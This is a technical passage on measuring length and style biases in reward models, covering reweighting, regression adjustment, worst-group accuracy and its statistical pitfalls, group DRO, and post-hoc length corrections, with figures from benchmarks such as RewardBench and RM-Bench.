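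For training, the relevant pairs are those the policy will produce, and their mix can change as training goes on. Sampling two answers to each prompt and comparing their lengths gives the share of matched pairs without any labels. Dividing the rest into aligned and conflicting pairs is harder because it requires knowing which answer is better. A program can determine this on tasks with checkable solutions, but the result may not hold for chat, since the wrong answer was usually longer in the programming pairs from Frick and colleagues.

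The weights also rely on an assumption. In the framework of Yang and colleagues, the source and target data contain the same groups in different proportions, and examples within each group have the same distribution in both. A policy can easily violate this assumption. If the responses in conflicting pairs differ by 500 words in the test set but by only 50 in the policy's output, the weighted score will overstate the harm a length bias does in training. Narrower groups reduce this problem but leave fewer pairs in each group.

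With two groups, the score for any mix is a weighted average of the two accuracies, $A_c$ and $A_a$. If a paper reports both accuracies and the group sizes, readers can choose their own target mix and compute the score for it. Yang and colleagues treat the target mix as unknown and guard against the worst case, which puts all the weight on the group with the lowest accuracy.

Reweighting cannot work when a group is empty, because its importance weight would require dividing by zero. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, for example, every correct answer has its result in a LaTeX box. Le and colleagues found the same problem in photographs of skin lesions, where 8,349 of the 17,881 benign cases had coloured patches stuck to the skin but none of the 2,513 malignant cases did. A classifier could learn that a patch means "benign", and no reweighting of these photographs would reveal it. The researchers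 had to add patches digitally to some of the malignant images, outside the lesion. The equivalent for reward models is to build the missing pairs, as Wu and colleagues did by swapping the answer formats.

### Reading off the result at equal length

Weights treat all the pairs in a group alike, while regression adjustment uses the size of the length difference. Let $\Delta_i$ be the length of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and fit

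$$\ln\frac{P(c_i = 1)}{1-P(c_i = 1)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \Delta_i$$

to the reward model's verdicts. The left side is the log-odds of a correct ranking. The slope $\beta_1$ describes how accuracy changes with the length difference, and setting $\Delta$ to zero gives an estimate of accuracy at equal length, $\sigma(\beta_0)$. The estimate draws on every pair and needs no threshold for what counts as a tie.

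The method came to prominence in rankings of chatbots. In 2024, length-controlled AlpacaEval estimated how often an automatic judge would prefer a chatbot's answers if they were as long as those of a reference model. In August of that year, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to human votes in Chatbot Arena, controlling for length and Markdown, and the ranking changed. Such a regression gives each chatbot a strength $\theta$ and each style feature a coefficient $\gamma$:

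$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \cdot (\text{style of } A - \text{style of } B)$$

The adjusted ranking then uses the strengths alone. In 2025 the site's researchers extended the method to the emotional tone of answers.

A recent application to reward models is Ghazaryan and Dönmez's *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). One of its tests gives a reward model a short context, such as "My professor is a Hispanic man", and two possible next sentences: a stereotype that follows from the context and a sentence unrelated to it. Across 2,123 such pairs, four of the five reward models studied in detail strongly preferred the stereotype. However, the unrelated sentences averaged 6.6 words and the stereotypes 8.4, so the models might simply have favoured longer sentences.

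The researchers checked this in two ways. They fitted the regression with lengths counted in each model's own tokens. They also replaced each unrelated sentence with another unrelated one that had almost exactly as many words as the stereotype. Converted from log-odds, these are the shares of pairs in which the model scored the stereotype higher:

| Reward model | Raw | Regression, at equal length | Length-matched sentences |
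|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 87.0% | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 86.6% | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 91.0% | 90.7% | 93.9% |
| InternLM2-7B | 44.2% | 41.6% | 42.2% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 94.7% | 94.4% | 95.9% |

Length explains almost none of the preference. Most of the figures change more when using the matched sentences than when using the regression, but the matched sentences are also different sentences, so the larger change may not be due to length.

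The same models did have a length bias on another test, in which they had to pick the more pleasant of two situations. The slope was between 0.07 and 0.14 per token for all five. At INF-ORM-70B's slope of 0.128, ten extra tokens in the right answer multiply the odds of a correct ranking by 3.6. Yet its accuracy at equal length was 41.7%, exactly the same as its raw accuracy, and no model's figure moved by more than about 2 points. The two situations had nearly the same average length (14.4 and 14.7 words), so the bias helped about as often as it hurt. A small adjustment therefore doesn't show that a model ignores length, and the slope should be reported as well. (All five models were close to chance here, mainly because of how the prompt posed the task.)

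Regression has a problem similar to the empty group when every pair has the same length difference $d$. The data then determine only the sum $\beta_0 + \beta_1 d$, and no sample size can separate the two terms. Ghazaryan and Dönmez had this problem with pairs of sentences that differ in a pronoun. Grammar did vary, since changing "she" to "they" also changed "was" to "were" in 34 of 240 pairs. Skywork-8B preferred the neutral version in 76% of those pairs and 54% of the others, so part of its apparent preference for neutral pronouns was due to the verb.

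### When the line is wrong

The regression assumes that each extra token changes the log-odds by the same amount. A reward model might instead give the longer answer a fixed bonus, regardless of the difference in length. If such a model ranks 85% of aligned pairs and 35% of conflicting pairs correctly, and the bonus acts on the log-odds, its accuracy at equal length is 64%, the midpoint of the two accuracies on the log-odds scale.

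Suppose that the preferred answer is 200 tokens longer in every aligned pair and 50 tokens shorter in every conflicting pair. The fitted line passes exactly through both groups and gives 46% at equal length. With the gaps reversed (50 tokens longer in aligned pairs, 200 shorter in conflicting ones), it gives 78%. The reward model is the same in both cases, and both fits look perfect because there are no pairs with length gaps between these two values to test the line against.

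The relationship between length difference and preference may well be curved in real data. In *Cheems*, people slightly preferred longer answers, but the preference reversed when the difference was very large, and a reward model trained on such choices could learn the same pattern. Fitting a curve helps if there are enough pairs with near-zero length differences to estimate it well there. A simpler check is to compare the adjusted figure with plain accuracy on the matched pairs, but this will often be noisy because adjustment is most attractive when matched pairs are scarce.

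The other difficulty is that longer answers are sometimes better. In a chatbot ranking, adjusting for length can lower the score of a system whose answers are longer because they explain more. Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, acknowledge a similar problem with tone, since their analysis is observational and a positive tone may go along with better answers.

Adjusting a reward model's accuracy is somewhat safer, because the outcome is whether the model agrees with the label. A model that always agreed would have no slope to remove, even if longer answers were usually better. For an imperfect model, a positive slope may still mean that long, thorough answers are easier to recognise as good, which is the same ambiguity that affects the signed gap. Adding more style features to the regression doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Few answers match in length, headings,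 lists and tone all at once, so the result for matched answers depends more on the assumed formula as features are added.

### How RewardBench 2 averages

RewardBench 2 (June 2025), a widely used benchmark, shows how much the choice of weights can matter. Malik and colleagues score each of the six domains separately and take the unweighted mean. In five domains, the reward model must score the one right answer above all three wrong ones.

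Questions in the Ties domain, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers, so the domain is scored differently. The score combines two conditions. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong answers must exceed the spread between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers. A reward model that strongly prefers "green" to "red" can fail the second condition even if it ranks both above "brown", whereas ordinary accuracy does not measure the size of such preferences.

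The domains differ in size by a factor of almost five, so a Ties question counts nearly five times as much as a Focus question. The table gives the published scores of a reward model and of a general language model used as a judge, with the mean computed both ways:

| Domain | Prompts | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 79.9 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 50.0 | 61.9 |
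| Math | 183 | 77.0 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | 94.0 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | 96.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | 72.9 | 81.1 |
| *Mean, equal domains* | | 78.4 | 79.5 |
| *Mean, weighted by prompts* | | 84.4 | 80.4 |

Gemini leads by about 1 point when each domain counts equally and trails by 4 when each prompt does. Neither mean is inherently correct. Weighting domains equally stops the domain with the most prompts from dominating, but a developer who needs a reward model for mathematics should look at the mathematics row.

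Having four answers also changes the neutral mix. If length is unrelated to quality, the preferred answer is the longest of the four in a quarter of the items, so a neutral mix contains 25% such items and 75% others. Giving the two groups equal weight would let a length-only rule score 50%, twice the score from guessing. At the neutral mix, the score in the $s$ and $q$ model becomes $s/4 + (1-s)q$, and using the shortcut raises the score only if $q$ is below one quarter.

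Weighting domains equally does not correct skew within a domain. *UNMASK* found that answers of more than 300 words were usually wrong in Focus, while section headers were associated with the preferred answer in Factuality. Equal weighting leaves both associations as strong as they were within their domains. How the items are constructed matters more here. For precise instruction following, Malik and colleagues took all four answers to a prompt from the same language model to keep their general quality similar. This may be why *UNMASK* found no significant surface feature in that domain.

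A reward model can exploit opposite skews even when they cancel out across the whole dataset. Suppose the longer answer is preferred in 80% of 500 chat pairs and 20% of 500 programming pairs. A rule that always picks the longer answer scores 50% overall. But a reward model can identify the type of task from the prompt. If it favours longer answers in chat and shorter ones in programming, it scores 80% without judging their content.

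Balancing inside each domain before averaging closes this gap. The four cells contain 400, 100, 100 and 400 pairs, and each gets a quarter of the weight. The two-way shortcut's accuracy then drops to 50%, and the effective sample size is again 640.

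## The accuracy of the worst group, and its statistics

Every weighted score needs a target mix, and developers often don't know which mix their reward model will face. Worst-group accuracy avoids the choice by taking the lowest group accuracy, $\min_g A_g$. A weighted average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so for any target shares $t_g$ that add up to 1,

$$\sum_g t_g A_g \;\ge\; \min_g A_g$$

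The two sides are equal when all the weight is on the group with the lowest accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the accuracy under the least favourable mix of the groups. Model A from the earlier example gets 85% of aligned pairs and 35% of conflicting pairs right. Its worst-group accuracy is 35%, which it would score on a test set of only conflicting pairs. Every other mix of the two groups gives a higher score.

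With just these two groups, the minimum can also be written as

$$\min(A_a, A_c) = \frac{A_a + A_c}{2} - \frac{|A_a - A_c|}{2}$$

which is balanced accuracy minus half the size of the signed gap. This separates models that balanced accuracy can't. Starling-RM-34B and Nemotron nearly tie on the Arena votes when both groups count equally, but their worst-group accuracies are 39% and about 57%.

The absolute value discards the direction of the bias. Shinoda and colleagues tested two length corrections for FsfairX on RM-Bench. With a fixed penalty per character, the model scored 82.39% on Easy and 59.55% on Hard. With the other correction, which uses regression to estimate the effect of length on reward and subtracts it, the model scored 59.64% on Easy and 80.07% on Hard. The lowest scores are almost identical, but the first correction still leaves a 23-point bias towards elaborate answers, while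 the second leaves a 20-point bias towards plain ones.

### Training against the least favourable mix

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues used the same reasoning to train image and text classifiers. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\ell_\theta\big]$$

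Here $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$ and $\ell_\theta$ is the loss on one example. In principle the method protects against every possible mix of the groups, but it only has to check each group separately, because the worst mix always consists of a single group.

On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which blond men are rare, group DRO alone did not improve on ordinary training. Worst-group accuracy on hair colour was 41.1% with both methods. Both networks had fitted nearly every training image, so no group had a high training loss to reduce. With early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from ordinary training's 25.0% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 91.8%. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, worst-group accuracy with early stopping was 66.0% for ordinary training and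 77.7% for group DRO.

Models also generalised worse on small groups. In one group DRO model for Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test images for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a tunable constant, so that training would give more weight to the small groups.

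### What the minimum leaves out

The inequality covers only changes in the proportions of the named groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* points out that the examples within a group can also change, especially in small groups, where the few training examples may represent the group badly. Its method lets each group's distribution shift during training, with larger shifts for smaller groups. As with reweighting, the inequality's guarantee no longer holds if the policy produces conflicting pairs unlike those in the test set.

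A group can also contain an unlabeled subgroup with lower accuracy. Suppose a reward model's lowest group accuracy is 70%, on pairs that conflict on length. If a quarter of those pairs also conflict on list structure, its accuracy could be 40% on that quarter and 80% on the rest. Splitting groups further can never raise the true minimum accuracy, so finer groups give a stronger guarantee if each has enough pairs to measure.

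Sometimes the lowest group is missing because nobody thought of it as a group. Shinoda and colleagues report that GRM scores 89.94% and 89.34% on the two length groups in RewardBench, but 88.96% overall. Since the overall score is lower than both, pairs of equal length must have lowered it. If the group sizes inferred earlier are right, GRM ranked 267 of the 315 equal-length pairs correctly, or about 85%. These pairs would then be its worst group on length, but the published table leaves them out.

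### Why the lowest score tends to be too low

Each measured accuracy is the true accuracy plus some sampling error. Taking the minimum tends to pick a group with bad luck as well as a group with low accuracy, so on average the result is lower than the true minimum. If all $K$ groups have the same true accuracy $p$ and $n$ pairs each, the expected minimum is roughly

$$p - c_K \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

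where $c_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two groups, 1.42 for eight and 2.07 for 32. The table gives the expected minimum for a reward model whose true accuracy is 80% in every group:

| Groups | 100 pairs in each group | 1,000 pairs divided among the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 79% |
| 4 | 76% | 77% |
| 8 | 74% | 75% |
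| 16 | 73% | 71% |
| 32 | 72% | 65% |

(The formula is slightly generous to small groups. An exact calculation lowers the last figure by about a point.)

The downward bias in measured worst-group accuracy is largest when the groups' true accuracies are equal. It almost disappears when one group is far below the others, because that group is lowest in nearly every sample. Worst-group accuracy therefore tends to underestimate models without a shortcut the most. On 800 aligned and 200 conflicting pairs, Model B, with a true accuracy of 72% in both groups, would have an expected minimum of about 70.6%. Model A's expected minimum would be 35%, its true worst-group accuracy.

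The number of groups also affects comparisons between attributes. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied six summaries of how much a model's performance differs between groups, such as the gap between the best and worst group. They simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups, and all six summaries overstated the true differences, more so with more groups. A model could seem less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands just because there are more languages. Likewise, a reward model's lowest accuracy over 27 crossed cells can't be compared with another's lowest accuracy over three.

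*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) tests image classifiers that output sets of labels meant to contain the right label 90% of the time, with a separate threshold for each of four groups. Average coverage over the groups was 90.24%, as intended, but coverage in the lowest group was 1.8 to 4.5 points below that average. The paper attributes this gap to taking the minimum over groups, because a procedure with a true coverage of exactly 90% in every group would have shown about the same gap.

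### Three pairs with bold text

Bold text, the fifth attribute in Shinoda and colleagues' split of RewardBench, shows how badly a small group can distort the minimum. On the conflicting pairs for bold text, the original FsfairX and its three corrected versions all scored 66.67%, while the original GRM and its three corrected versions all scored 100%. The 70-billion-parameter INF also scored 66.67%, despite getting 96.60% of all pairs right.

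The paper doesn't report how many pairs there were. Scores of two-thirds and 100% are both possible only if the number of pairs is a multiple of three. Six pairs would also allow 83.33%, which never occurs in the nine results, so three is the most likely number. The scores on the aligned pairs (92%, 94% and 98%) fit a group of 50. If these sizes are right, a rule that always picked the answer with more bold text would be correct on 50 of the 53 pairs whose answers differ in the amount of bold text.

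The 95% Wilson interval is 21% to 94% for two correct out of three, and 44% to 100% for three out of three. Wilson's method works better than the usual standard error in tiny samples. The intervals overlap so much that we can't tell from these pairs whether GRM and INF differ in accuracy. A model that was right 96.60% of the time on pairs of this kind would still get at least one of three wrong in about 10% of samples.

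Worst-group accuracy over all ten groups nevertheless depends on them:

| Reward model | Lowest of all ten groups | Lowest without the conflicting bold-text group |
|---|---|---|
| GRM | 85.57% | 85.57% |
| INF | 66.67% | 90.72% |
| FsfairX | 66.67% | 71.13% |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 66.67% | 77.32% |
| FsfairX with regression on length | 66.67% | 78.35% |
| FsfairX with neuron intervention | 66.67% | 72.16% |

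(The neuron intervention, Shinoda and colleagues' own method, replaces the activity of neurons that track surface features with a typical value.)

One more correct verdict would raise INF's worst-group accuracy by 24 points and move it from a tie for last place to first. The same group also makes the effect of the corrections hard to see. When that group is excluded, FsfairX scores lowest on the 97 conflicting pairs for exclamation marks, where both length corrections help. Even that group is fairly small, so the 95% interval around the original 71.13% runs from 61% to 79%.

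### When another group becomes the worst

Large groups of equal size don't guarantee a stable minimum. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, examined this in November 2026 for prompt optimization, in which a program rewrites a language model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best on labelled data. They tested prompts for Gemma 3 12B on three tasks:

- CivilComments: is a comment toxic? The groups are eight identities that a comment may mention.
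- MultiNLI: does one sentence contradict another? The groups are ten genres.
- Multilingual toxicity: is a comment toxic? The groups are six languages.

Each group had 400 to 500 examples, half with each label, and its score was the mean of the accuracies on the two labels. To see how much the results depended on the sample, Marchenko and Somov drew 4,000 new test sets from the original examples, with replacement. They also split the test set into random halves 100 times. When the 95% interval for the difference between two prompts excluded zero in one half, they checked whether the difference had the same sign in the other half.

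| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group stays the worst when resampled | 47% | 91% | 93% |
| Downward bias of the minimum (points) | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Same sign in the other half: worst group | 60.3% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| Same sign: mean of the worst quarter of groups | 68.5% | 92.9% | same as the minimum |
| Same sign: mean of all groups | 89.0% | 97.1% | 94.8% |

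Two random signs agree half the time, so 60.3% is not much better than chance. The minimum also produced a clear difference to check in only 0.5% of all comparisons between prompts on CivilComments. On MultiNLI the minimum did much better because one genre, *verbatim*, scored lowest for every prompt.

These were classification tasks, but worst-group accuracy is also a minimum over groups for reward models, and their groups are often smaller. RewardBench has only 97 conflicting pairs for exclamation marks, so small differences between reward models on that group may well be less repeatable than small differences between classifiers on CivilComments.

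Worst-group accuracy can also understate an improvement when a different group becomes the worst. One optimized prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points, from 72.1% to 78.2%. But accuracy on German fell from 77.7% to 74.5%, which became the new minimum, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. Marchenko and Somov recommend reporting the change in the initially worst group as well as the change in the minimum. A reward model that corrects a length bias could show the same pattern if its accuracy rises on conflicting pairs but falls on another group.

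Choosing the prompt with the highest worst-group score adds an upward bias, because the winner tends to have been lucky. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points over the starting prompt. If none of the 36 had been better than the starting prompt, the luckiest would still have gained 2.7 points on average, so the gain is no evidence of improvement. On MultiNLI, the best gain was 3.8 points, against 1.4 expected from luck. On all three tasks, luck alone produced a gain in worst-group accuracy about three times as large as the gain in accuracy on the whole test. A leaderboard that ranks dozens of reward models by their worst group has the same problem.

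Marchenko and Somov also divided the MultiNLI examples into random groups, which have no real differences between them. With one group, 17 of 22 optimized prompts were significantly better than the original. When the same predictions were split into ten random groups, typically none were. A failure to find a difference in worst-group accuracy may therefore only mean that the groups are too small.

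### Larger groups and honest intervals

The simplest remedy is to leave out groups below a minimum size. At 80% accuracy, a 95% interval of plus or minus 10 points requires about 60 pairs, and plus or minus 5 points requires about 250. A minimum of 60 would remove the bold-text group, which has three pairs, and keep the exclamation-mark group, which has 97. However, a minimum removes the rarest groups, where the shortcut may do the most harm. A report should list these groups as unmeasured, because omitting them without comment would suggest that the model had passed. Building more pairs for these groups is better when the budget allows it.

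An interval for each group shows the uncertainty in its accuracy, but with more groups, it is more likely that at least one interval is wrong. To be 95% sure about all the groups together, a developer can divide the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of groups. With eight groups of 100 pairs, all measured at 80%, this puts the lower limit for each group at about 70%. The lowest of these limits is also a safe lower limit for the true worst-group accuracy. This method is cautious, since even if the reward model in this example has no weak group, the developer can only conclude that its worst-group accuracy is above about 70%.

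Resampling the test set and taking the lowest group accuracy each time doesn't reliably give a valid interval. Sampling error in the original test set already pulls the minimum down, and resampling adds more. Lum and colleagues showed the same problem for the variance between groups. In their simulations with 100 groups, ordinary resampled 95% intervals contained the true variance 10% to 15% of the time when the groups really differed, and never when they were equal.

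For the variance, an exact correction exists:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{measured variance}\big] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{g=1}^{K}\sigma_g^2$$

where $\sigma_g$ is the standard error of group $g$'s accuracy. Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. With 100 pairs per group and 80% accuracy everywhere, the measured accuracies have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the correction brings the estimated variance back to about zero. For resampled data, Lum and colleagues subtract nearly twice as much to allow for the second layer of error. Their intervals then contained the true value 93% to 99.7% of the time.

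The corrected variance estimates how much the groups differ, but it can't replace the minimum because it doesn't identify the worst group or estimate its accuracy. For a single attribute with one aligned and one conflicting group, the signed gap in accuracy is simpler. It needs no correction, because the measured difference between two groups fixed in advance is right on average.

A developer can also remove the downward bias by splitting the data, finding the group with the lowest accuracy on one half of the pairs and measuring that group's accuracy on the other half. The second measurement is an unbiased estimate of that group's accuracy, but it uses only half the pairs and will overestimate the true minimum if the group chosen on the first half is not the worst one.

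### Averaging the worst few

When there are many groups, the mean accuracy of the worst few is steadier than the accuracy of the single worst. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) proposed using this mean in *Stylized Meta-Album*, for image datasets of photographs redrawn in 20 artistic and natural styles. Each dataset has 400 groups, one for each combination of subject and style, and their fairness tests used up to 144 at a time. They argue that the single minimum is too sensitive to outliers and small samples to be used for choosing training settings. When there were many groups, choosing settings by the mean accuracy of the $M$ worst groups led to better worst-group accuracy in the final test.

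Averaging the accuracies of the worst quarter of groups, instead of taking the minimum, can improve the measurement only modestly. If eight groups of 100 pairs each have a true accuracy of 80%, the expected average of the two lowest measured accuracies is about 75.4%, compared with 74.3% for the lowest alone. A mediocre group can also raise the average enough to hide a very bad one. With too few groups, the average is the same as the minimum. For example, the worst quarter of six languages is a single language. A low quantile of the group accuracies has similar limits.

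Smoother versions of the minimum, which give low-scoring groups more weight while still counting the others, agreed in sign between halves 87% to 89% of the time on CivilComments. But Marchenko and Somov found that the smoothed scores ranked prompts almost exactly as the plain mean did, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, so the scores were stable largely because they no longer measured the worst group.

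### Testing for a drop in confidence

Instead of estimating the minimum, a developer can test each possible weakness and limit the number of false alarms. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, do this by changing the pairs in a test set and checking whether the reward model becomes less confident in the preferred answer. Confidence here is the Bradley–Terry probability $\sigma(m_i)$, where $m_i$ is the margin between the two rewards. The test works as follows:

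1. For every pair, subtract the confidence after the change from the confidence before it.
2. Divide the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences. This is the effect size.
3. Flip the signs of the differences at random many times. If the change had no effect, a drop would be as likely as a rise, so the flipped data show how large a drop could arise by luck.
4. Take the share of random flips that give at least as large a drop as the real data. This is the p-value, apart from a small adjustment that keeps it above zero.

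The method flags a weakness only if the p-value is low and the effect size exceeds a margin set in advance. Because each pair is compared with itself, differences in topic or difficulty between pairs cancel out.

Zang and colleagues applied ten changes to RM-Bench pairs and tested 26 reward models, including language models used as judges. Five changes altered the prompt, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant web link, and five altered the answers, for example by lengthening them, adding Markdown or translating them. This gives 260 tests on the chat pairs alone. At the usual 5% level, about 13 would be significant if no change had any effect.

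Zang and colleagues use a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. For $L$ tests and a permitted share $\alpha$, it finds the largest $k$ such that at least $k$ of the p-values are no higher than $\alpha k/L$, and flags those results. With ten tests and $\alpha = 0.05$, a single low p-value must be at most 0.005 to pass, but five p-values of 0.025 all pass together. Zang and colleagues also loosen the threshold for changes that seem more likely to have an effect.

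The paper states that 21 of the 26 models failed on both kinds of change in chat, but in its table, 15 models have significant drops of both kinds and 22 have a significant drop of at least one kind. By any of these counts, most of the models had a detectable weakness, most often when synonyms replaced words in the answers or the answers were in another language.

The method has three limits for studying shortcuts. First, confidence depends on the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten changes the confidence but not the rankings. Second, the paired test requires two versions of the same pair, which collected data don't have. RM-Bench has them, so a developer could compare the same correct and incorrect answers when their styles match and when they conflict. Third, a group can be too small for any test to give a significant result. The bold-text group has three pairs, so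 there are only eight ways to flip the signs and the p-value can't be below about one in eight.

### Choosing a model by its groups

Group scores are noisy, but ignoring them can do more harm than the noise. Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop training a classifier on six image, text and medical datasets. Stopping at the highest average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points lower, on average, than the best available stopping point. The gap ranged from 1.9 points on one image dataset to 30.9 on chest X-rays. Stopping when the accuracy of the worst *class* was highest left a gap of only 1.8 points and required no information about the spurious attribute.

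Whether a similar loss occurs with preference pairs depends on the candidate models. Model A has higher aggregate accuracy than Model B, but its worst-group accuracy is 37 points lower. In the 2024 Chatbot Arena results, Athene-RM-70B had the highest aggregate accuracy of the 13 reward models and was right on 55.81% of the conflicting pairs. Nemotron had the best worst-group accuracy, an estimated 57%, so choosing by aggregate accuracy would have given up only about 1 point. Choosing Starling-RM-34B, which came third, would have given up about 18.

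Using the worst class as a substitute for the worst group doesn't carry over to reward models, because the class of a preference pair only records the order of its answers, so the developer has to measure the spurious attribute.

Yang and colleagues also found that worst-case precision tended to fall as worst-group accuracy rose. Precision is the share of cases given a label that have it, whereas worst-group accuracy is a form of recall, the share of cases with a label that the classifier finds. A classifier can find more members of a rare class by applying its label more freely, but it will then mislabel more cases as belonging to that class.

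This trade-off does have a counterpart in pairs. Accuracy on conflicting pairs is the recall for "the shorter answer is better". The matching precision is the share of the model's votes for the shorter answer that are correct:

$$\frac{(1-\pi)A_c}{(1-\pi)A_c + \pi(1-A_a)}$$

At a base rate of 0.8, Model B has 72% accuracy on conflicting pairs, but when it picks the shorter answer it is right only 39% of the time. Aligned pairs are so common that its errors on them outnumber its correct choices on conflicting pairs. Adding the length bonus that maximises aggregate accuracy raises the precision of its shorter-answer choices to 64% but lowers its accuracy on conflicting pairs to 27%.

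On a test set with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting pairs, Model B's precision would rise to 72%, the same as its accuracy. Its low precision at a base rate of 0.8 therefore comes from the skew, not from a fault in the model. The low precision still matters to a developer who uses the reward model on similarly skewed pairs, for instance to decide when a short answer should replace a long one.

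Ranking reward models by worst-group accuracy can also favour one that is weak at judging content. In the uncorrected RM-Bench results tabulated earlier, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct has the highest worst-group accuracy (57.5%) but the lowest Normal score, while INF has the highest Normal score but a worst-group accuracy of only 52.4%. INF would probably be the better reward model for choosing between candidate answers in the same style.

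## How group scores can be gamed

A developer can raise a reward model's worst-group accuracy without making the model better at judging content. Sometimes a developer does this deliberately by changing the model to fit the metric. Probably more often, a developer sincerely tries to remove a bias, keeps the version that scores best, and ends up with the same kind of model. The published cases all seem to be honest. Intent matters for assigning blame, but a score that honest tuning can inflate doesn't protect against a dishonest developer, and the same checks work for both.

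### Reversing the shortcut

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, introduced a length correction that needs no retraining and no labels. They assume that a reward is the sum of an unbiased reward and a term that depends only on length:

$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(|x|)$$

where $|x|$ is the number of characters in the answer. The method, locally weighted regression, estimates $b$ from the scores themselves:

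1. Score every answer in the collection and record its length.
2. For each answer, take the share of all answers closest to it in length (90% on RewardBench, a third in larger collections).
3. Fit a straight line that predicts reward from length for these neighbours, giving more weight to the nearest ones.
4. Read off the line at the answer's own length. This is the typical reward for an answer that long.
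5. Repeat the fit a few times, giving less weight to answers whose rewards were far from the line.
6. Subtract the typical reward from the answer's reward.

Correcting for length removes only the bias if answers of every length are equally good on average. Across 33 reward models, the correction raised RewardBench scores by an average of 2.9 points.

Shinoda and colleagues applied it to two reward models on RM-Bench, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs and the plainer style in Hard pairs. The last row is from the benchmark's 2024 leaderboard.

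| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Mean | Lowest | Easy − Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.43 | 75.74 | 49.82 | 71.33 | 49.82 | +38.6 |
| FsfairX, corrected | 59.64 | 74.13 | 80.07 | 71.28 | 59.64 | −20.4 |
| GRM | 86.68 | 71.47 | 45.68 | 67.95 | 45.68 | +41.0 |
| GRM, corrected | 69.52 | 70.20 | 66.96 | 68.89 | 66.96 | +2.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B, uncorrected | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 | 57.5 | −11.9 |

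For GRM, the correction worked as intended, making the three accuracies nearly equal while lowering accuracy on Normal by about 1 point. For FsfairX, it replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. The mean accuracy barely changed, but the lowest accuracy rose by almost 10 points. In the model with a fixed style bonus, the bonus went from +0.60 to −0.30 standard deviations of the content margin. Worst-group accuracy ignores the direction of a bias, so it can rise when a correction reverses the bias and halves its size.

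Ranking by Hard accuracy alone would be even worse, since FsfairX would gain 30 points. SOLAR led the 2024 leaderboard on Hard but ranked 14th of 20 on average, and its accuracy was close to chance in mathematics (52.3%) and programming (49.6%).

The overcorrection may come from pooling different prompts. Suppose a collection has a chat question with answers of 100 and 200 words and a coding question with answers of 600 and 700 words. The reward model gives the longer answer in each pair an extra half point. It also gives both coding answers 5 points more than the chat answers, for reasons unrelated to length. A straight line fitted to the four scores rises by 0.98 points per 100 words, because its slope includes the difference between the tasks as well as the effect of length. Subtracting this line turns the half-point bonus into a penalty of 0.48 points. A local fit with a wide neighbourhood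 can go wrong in the same way, and RM-Bench's programming answers are much longer than its chat answers.

Fein and colleagues found this pattern when they tested the correction on new prompts with 64 answers each. Across five reward models, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when all the AlpacaEval answers were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation changed sign for three of the five models (from +0.09 to −0.23 in the largest case). On grade-school mathematics questions, four reward models had almost no length correlation before the correction and a positive correlation of 0.07 to 0.15 after it.

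A reversed bias can also affect the labels a reward model produces. When Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to label training data, it scored the longer answer higher in 63.2% of pairs before the correction and 41.7% after it. For GRM, the share changed little, from 54.9% to 52.7%. The corrected FsfairX still did 7.5 points better on RewardBench when the preferred answer was longer, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the reversal.

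Training can reverse a bias too. Fein and colleagues compared correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, first at similar lengths (171 and 184 words on average) and then with the correct solution expanded to 477 words. An older reward model based on DeBERTa did much better with the expanded solutions. Four newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to avoid rewarding length, did 7.5 to 25 points worse. Some of this drop may be justified, since an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the expansions and could have added errors or padding. The experiment has no expanded incorrect solutions, so it can't measure a full signed gap.

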